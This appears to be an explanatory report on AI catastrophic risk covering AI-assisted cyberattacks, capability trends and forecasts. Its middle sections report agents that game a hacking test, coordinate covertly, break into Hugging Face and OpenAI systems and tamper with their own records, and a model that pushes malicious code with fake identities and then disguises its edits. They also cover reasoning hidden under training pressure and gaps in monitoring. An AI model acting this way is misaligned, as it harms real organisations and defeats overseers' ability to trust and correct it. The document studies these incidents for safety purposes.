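- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. A good security team might have stopped the attack. Some organisations do not have one that works, however. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which US government testers broke into two such organisations. Only one detected and contained the intrusion.
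- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Most attackers would have to get through that stage, although one with a stolen password might not.
- One of the usual security features was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment. Cloud services might have presented the models with unfamiliar defences, but careless users and old equipment often give attackers additional ways in.

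The goal was also narrow, since the models did not have to cause damage or stay hidden for weeks while they stole data. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person directing the model could have improved the results.

Other tests suggest that these models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, called "Elite".

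Zero Energy is good evidence that a frontier model without safeguards can break into a reasonably secure company network on its own, but not that the same model could shut down a country's banks. At $168 a run, though, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000 and would not need to succeed every time.

### What attackers have already done

Real attackers have so far used weaker Claude models, and have still done a great deal of harm. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

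One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage of its operations. When security products detected its malware, AI agents automatically rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. The group also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

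Criminals seeking money were just as active. Anthropic suspects that several of them belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. At an energy company, the attackers said they could remotely control the current from electric-car chargers in customers' homes. This would be closer to a threat to physical infrastructure than data theft is, but Anthropic reported it only as the attackers' claim.

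Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 give a broader picture. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. Neither the cases nor the bans can show how many attackers Anthropic missed, or how many used other companies' models.

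*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that ordinary good security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were also "noisy" and so easy to detect, although future versions might not be.

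This supports a version of the sceptics' point about knowledge, since attackers already knew about these weaknesses or could have learned about them without AI. But finding them in thousands of organisations used to take many skilled people. Anthropic describes individuals working alone who ran campaigns against several victims at once, which would have required a team only a year earlier. AI provides labour as well as knowledge, so the sceptics' argument is less reassuring here than in biology.

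### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders appear to have benefited from the same models. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a programme that tests frontier models for protecting public services. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026. By late September, attacks had not risen comparably. The evidence then seemed to favour the optimists, but only two months later the NCSC announced the marked rise.

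Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks that AI favours attackers for now. An attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and automated systems learn and operate well when success is that clear. A defender often cannot tell whether a change has made a network safer. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. People therefore have to check each defensive action, so defenders cannot hand work over to AI as freely as attackers can.

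His argument is mainly about protecting networks that are already running. Defenders are better placed when they use AI to find flaws before software goes on sale, because they can test a fix without interrupting anyone's business. Finding flaws early could, over time, leave attackers with less to exploit, but it does not help an organisation that has yet to install the fix. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

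No cyberattack using AI has yet caused a catastrophe, and even the worst of Anthropic's cases fall well short of one. But this record mostly reflects what attackers can do with models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. That model had been on sale for only about two weeks when AISI published its results, and customers get it with safeguards.

Current models already give attackers dangerous help in cybersecurity, with documented cases of theft and espionage. The Zero Energy results suggest that the strongest models could do considerably more if someone removed their safeguards. Whether this poses an imminent risk of catastrophe depends on whether those safeguards hold and on how many organisations fix their known weaknesses before open-weight models, which are months behind the strongest models, reach the same capability.

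## Whether current models could cause a catastrophe by their own actions

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without a human attacker. It would need both the ability to do great damage and a tendency to act against its instructions. A model that disobeys but lacks this ability would mostly cause minor problems, though a capable model that follows instructions is still dangerous if someone misuses it.

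Ability is easier to measure than disposition. It can be tested on simulated networks, for example, whereas a disposition may appear only in particular circumstances, and nobody knows in advance which ones. In two incidents in July 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations and people that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are good evidence about disposition but weaker evidence about ability, because the agents did little damage.

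### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden text called a flag. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. It had also left off some of the safeguards it uses on its public models, to measure what the models could do.

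Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

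Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents shared, and others soon replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

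Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI was not running that check. They got into Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader, using login details they found exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, including more than 90% of those already established on the message board.

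The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, so the investigators could see why they joined the attack. Many recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. One hesitated to harm a real company's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn about the grading. About 7% tampered with the record of their own actions, in what appeared to be small tests. The agents that explained their interest in tampering wanted to fool the grader rather than people.

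The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied to a public page. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security team detected the activity that day. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products.

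### What caused it

METR concluded that the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the agents could organise ambitious projects because there were many of them and they had large computing budgets. It did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating were rewarded and became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased, which OpenAI thinks was a side effect of training agents to work in teams. Some employees had seen agents using message boards in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

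The company also blames missing safeguards. It has monitors that check agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running during this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

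That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when so many agents run at once. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack something they shouldn't, that is 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten. In July, one agent was enough to start the main message board.

OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. This casts more doubt on METR's account of the agents' motives than on the break-in itself, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

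### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out, AISI, a government tester, had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

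Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI warned that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

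As at OpenAI, the task was hard, and a set-up mistake sometimes led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told it to leave real people alone, because AISI assumed that a model with alignment training would not need that instruction.

AISI replayed the scenario in a simulated copy to test one possible defence of the model, that it took the people for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent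 case.

AISI (2026) reported in October that, in replays, Mythos 5 attacked just as often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This information should have reduced the rate if the original attack had been an honest mistake. The replays cannot establish whether it was, because their targets were simulated, and a model that had worked this out would have had reason to ignore the warning. But that explanation fits poorly with the model's statements about harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

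Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The next models may be safer if training is the cause, but they may behave worse outside tests than in them if recognition is.

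### Results that point the other way

Other tests have gone better. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. In rare cases during training, though, the model tried to game its grading.

These results are compatible with what happened in July. The agents in July were mostly trying to pass a test by any means they could find, whereas a model that sabotages monitoring is working against the people who oversee it. There is much more evidence for the first kind of misbehaviour than for the second. This is reassuring about motives, but the motive may matter little to a company whose servers have been hacked. Tests of temptation also cover only the situations their designers thought of, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for a message board.

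*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own records after the attack on Hugging Face. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, and no others as serious.

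In all four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, then connected it by mistake. Claude's behaviour was therefore more excusable than Mythos 5's in AISI's test. The four incidents came from 481 million transcripts, but most of those probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the fraction does not show how often it misbehaves when it can. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

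### Anthropic's rating of its own models

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos 5 the same "very low" rating in June. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its general rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The report also covers Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

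The Risk Report asks whether a model could use its access to an organisation's systems to make a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could undermine safety research, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself to outside computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument that these are unlikely. Its main steps are:

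- Current models are probably bad at hiding what they do. In tests they struggle to reason without writing their reasoning down, or to disguise their actions.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do catastrophic harm.
- Severe misalignment that showed up in many situations would probably have come to light already.
- Severe misalignment limited to particular situations is harder to rule out, but a model acting on it would probably need many attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one.

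Taken together, these steps would support a rating of "very low". Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

The argument depends heavily on its first step. If a model could hide its behaviour well, the lack of evidence for severe misalignment would mean little and monitoring might catch nothing. Several safeguards would fail together, so it would be wrong to multiply their separate chances of failure. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would then fail too.

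Mowshowitz thinks the first step is probably true for now, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. Claude may have had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic discovered this only when it checked after OpenAI's incident. He also objects that there may be routes to disaster beyond the eight that were ruled out. Much of the harm at OpenAI was a by-product of cheating, whereas the Risk Report focuses on models that do harm on purpose. Even so, he agrees with the overall rating of "low".

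Another reason for caution is that training can teach models to hide their reasoning. In October, Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for what the model wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anthropic's Risk Report discloses that the company has also exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. This doesn't show that Claude hides anything important, but it makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour.

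The Risk Report covers events up to 15 July but also takes account of what came to light later. The attack on Hugging Face made Anthropic less confident in part of its case against severe misalignment. The company also noted that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's incident, and it published its assessment of them in October.

### Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months

The incidents in July did little damage, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes to the agents' limited ability. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. Because AI is improving so quickly, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to meet the definition of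 a catastrophe in Anthropic's 2023 policy. He wrote in September 2026, so 6 to 12 months later is about March to September 2027.

His starting point is sound. Models from two companies took serious unauthorised actions against real targets, and AISI's replays found similar tendencies in other models. The rest of his inference is less certain.

Such a catastrophe would first require agents to become much better at attacking networks. There is already some evidence that they are improving, since GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, never beat AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every run. But nobody was defending that network, and the internet consists of a vast number of different networks, many with security teams that would respond. Hugging Face locked the July agents out within about two days of the main intrusion. Those agents also depended on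 OpenAI's computers, so ending their runs stopped them.

A botnet could avoid that weakness if the hijacked machines ran ordinary malicious software that kept working after the agents stopped. It could also do enormous damage without reaching every network. A botnet that damaging therefore seems much more likely than Amodei's claim about the "entire internet."

The inference also assumes that more capable models will misbehave as much as present ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI has found that models cheat in more complicated ways as they improve, and its training made cheating more common before anyone corrected it. But models available at the same time can differ widely. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 3%. Developers can also train against a fault once they know about it. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping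 when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is too early to know how well this will work outside the situations used in training.

A swarm would also need some reason to take over so many computers. The agents in July had a narrow goal, but they collected passwords, internet access and control of other machines because they thought these might be useful to the group. More capable agents might do the same on a larger scale without wanting to harm anyone. But the agents would gain little from most of the world's computers, and nothing in either incident suggests that they would keep going once they had what they needed.

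Finally, Amodei is describing what could happen if safeguards do not keep up, and OpenAI has already changed its own. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If these measures work, a repeat of the July incident should be much shorter. But they apply only at OpenAI, which expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

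### Whether the tests exaggerate the danger

The conditions in July were unusually likely to produce bad behaviour. The developers had told the agents to hack something, removed safeguards, and in many cases set impossible tasks. An office assistant that summarises documents has far less reason to attack anyone. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

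The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. In another case, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software package, but the agent exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface and copied the original. Companies also give agents long, difficult tasks in ordinary work, and some of those tasks will turn out to be impossible. The tests probably exaggerate how often models behave this way, but they show that models can do so without anyone asking them to.

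The evidence about models in use now therefore supports a more limited claim than Amodei's. When a task is very hard and the usual safeguards are missing, some models will break into real organisations or deceive real people, and their developers may not notice for days or even months. No incident has shown that a current model could cause a catastrophe this way or has tried to. Amodei's swarm is a forecast about future models, and it depends on their abilities growing faster than developers can correct and monitor them. GPT-6.2 Astra is already more capable than the July agents, but their behaviour does not show what it would do in the same position.

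## How much time is left before more dangerous systems

Runway, the time left before a danger arrives, has two parts. The first, the time to arrival, lasts until any AI system has a given dangerous capability. The second lasts from then until the capability is widely available, for example in an open-weight model that runs on a home computer. In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this second period the "adaptation buffer".

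The buffer before a dangerous capability spreads is temporary, because the cost of matching a capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She concludes that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability from terrorists indefinitely, and should use the buffer to prepare for its spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that controlling what developers build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

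The buffer helps only against misuse. A terrorist group without access to a company's best model has to wait until it can get an equivalent. But a model can attack other companies' servers during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, before it or anything like it has spread. Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control.

People draw opposite conclusions about urgency from the same forecast. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites another observation of Toner's. Before ChatGPT, people who expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years were said to have short timelines, and they argued that work should start at once because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought such work premature. Today many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, though preparation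 may still take as long as before.

### A simple model

Whether there is enough time depends on how long a precaution takes to design, build and test, which is its lead time. A rough calculation is:

runway = capability doublings left × time per doubling

Work must begin while:

runway > lead time + interval between tests

The interval matters because a model could reach the warning level the day after a test, and nobody would notice until the next one.

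In a hypothetical example, a dangerous capability is four doublings away and the precaution against it takes 15 months to put in place. If capability doubles every six months, the danger arrives in 24 months, 9 months after the precaution is ready. If it doubles every three months, the danger arrives in 12 months, 3 months before the precaution is ready.

Suppose developers also test every three months. They then need to begin work 18 months before more dangerous systems arrive, which is three doublings at the slower pace and six at the faster one. An alarm that was early enough last year can therefore be too late this year, even if the test and the precaution haven't changed.

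The pace may also change. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, four doublings take about 16.4 months instead of 24. That is just enough time to build the precaution if work starts today, but not if people wait three months for the next test.

The weakest part of the model is the number of doublings left, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. Companies can allow for this with a safety buffer, but they have to guess its size. Lead times are uncertain too, and could shrink if AI helps build the safeguards. The pace of doubling is easier to measure, although the results vary widely between measures.

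### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR records or estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve for each AI agent that shows how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

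In its first dataset, METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In the invented example, four doublings would take 28 months at the slower rate. At the faster rate they would take 16 months, leaving one month to spare.

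The best models have since become too capable for the tests to measure well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

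The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters read far too much into such curves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI's horizon on real work doubled every four months, as on the benchmark, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

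This is a good reason to expect more time before AI can run a research programme by itself. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is as easy to check as in METR's tasks. Being poor at designing evaluations would not stop GPT-6.2 Astra from breaking into a company's network.

### Better prediction

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the calculation starts with the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gives the right word a 25% chance scores 1.39, and one that gives it a 50% chance scores 0.69, so a lower loss is better.

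In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki judged the need for shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh the help that publishing it gave competitors. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year afterwards.

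The fast progress may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up, and extending the new trend line far into the future would be a mistake. The broader capability indexes do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesized that differences in how well models use long outputs could explain the mismatch.

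Much of what makes a model useful or dangerous also doesn't show up in its loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, does not affect the loss. Someone tracking only loss would not have seen that o3 was more capable, even though it matched top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

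### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress in AI research affects the time left before more dangerous systems more than progress in most other fields does, because it can shorten every later doubling. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The paper counted a model as twice as efficient as an expert if it reached the expert's score with half the computing power for experiments.

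Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing power they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. At these rates, four doublings would take a year for efficiency and nearly five years for final scores. Efficiency is probably the better guide to the speed of AI research, because experiments use scarce chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problems, so their test does not show whether a model can choose good ones.

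Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and the share cannot keep growing exponentially, because 26% can double only once before it approaches 100%. The last part of the work may also be the hardest to automate.

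METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. These conclusions are hard to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

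Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, worked out what a doubling would imply. The argument of Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has four steps:

- Capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
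- Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work done. Researchers must then get through 4 to 9 times as much.
- Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up needed by now is higher, perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put theirs at about 12.
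- Better AI speeds up the researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The extrapolation also assumes that the speed-up will keep compounding, but it may have been a one-time gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and also attributed it to reasoning models.

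If nostalgebraist is right, the time left is about half what people would have estimated from the old trend, but that estimate is no longer shrinking, whereas if Cotra is right, each new model shortens it again. The public data are consistent with both views. METR's investigators, who saw more than the public, attributed most of the acceleration to AI automation. This supports Cotra's view, but outsiders cannot check their reasons.

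These figures track general ability and do not directly measure how close systems are to being dangerous. A catastrophe requires specific skills, access to the right systems and safeguards that fail. Specific skills can also appear suddenly, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network. Such a jump can happen even when general ability improves smoothly, and the general trend gives little idea of when to expect it.

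### How long before everyone has it

The adaptation buffer is now short. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. If open models stay as far behind closed ones in cybersecurity as they are now, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills, and remove its refusals, in about May or June 2027. For Claude Mythos Preview, which beat a weakly defended AISI network in April, the same calculation gives October or November 2026. These dates are rough because the gap is an average across tests and may be different for any one skill. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have its skills immediately.

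Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so a capability takes somewhat longer than three or seven months to spread after it first appears. But the public can't use those extra weeks to prepare if it doesn't know the model exists.

Six or seven months is enough time to install an existing patch, but probably not to replace the old software in a country's hospitals or develop a universal flu vaccine, which is one of the measures Toner suggests. She also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Some of these could start before a dangerous model exists, and Toner wants people to begin as soon as they can clearly foresee a capability. In 2025, she thought models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly foreseeable. A later laboratory trial by Hong and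 colleagues found that models helped novices less than she might have expected, but preparing for a pandemic would be useful anyway.

Toner also favours keeping the most capable models private for a while, to lengthen the buffer. She admits that all this may fail if several threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. She argues against trying to stop the spread of AI forever, but she is not arguing that there is plenty of time.

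### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world differ by decades. Forethought collects several, and METR's Thomas Kwa made another in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
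| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Thomas Kwa, METR | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI can do all remote work | 2045 |

The forecasts are for different events, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The forecasters are also less certain than a single year suggests. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 years to 100. Forecasts also change quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly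 human-level general ability, fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates instead of picking a year. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot ignore the risk, even though an eruption is unlikely. Planners also cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it may last until the change happens. He recommends that governments put more effort into the early cases than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for them.

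Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the hypothetical precaution with a 15-month lead time would have had a more than 10% chance of coming too late, even if work had begun as soon as he made the forecast. Starting two years later would raise that chance to more than a quarter.

Ord also warns against planning only for transformative AI to arrive early. A new research field or a career in government can take many years to produce results, and people who predict a specific year may lose credibility if they turn out to be wrong. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five.

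For some dangers, these forecasts are an upper limit on the time left, since a narrow system could do great damage long before AI can do all remote work. Someone who accepts Erdil's forecast of 2045 can still think that banks and hospitals need better defences by next summer.

### Whether there will be a clear warning

All of this assumes that people will notice when little time is left. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He begins with an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a form. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When two actors sat with them and ignored it, only 10% reported it. People look to others to see whether there is an emergency, and the others look just as calm. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is mainly useful for letting everyone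 know that everyone else knows there is a fire, so that nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no clear signal that would get everyone to agree it was time to act. Experts would keep disagreeing until very late, and people would find a way to explain why each impressive new system was less alarming than it seemed. Even the people building a technology can be badly wrong about how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

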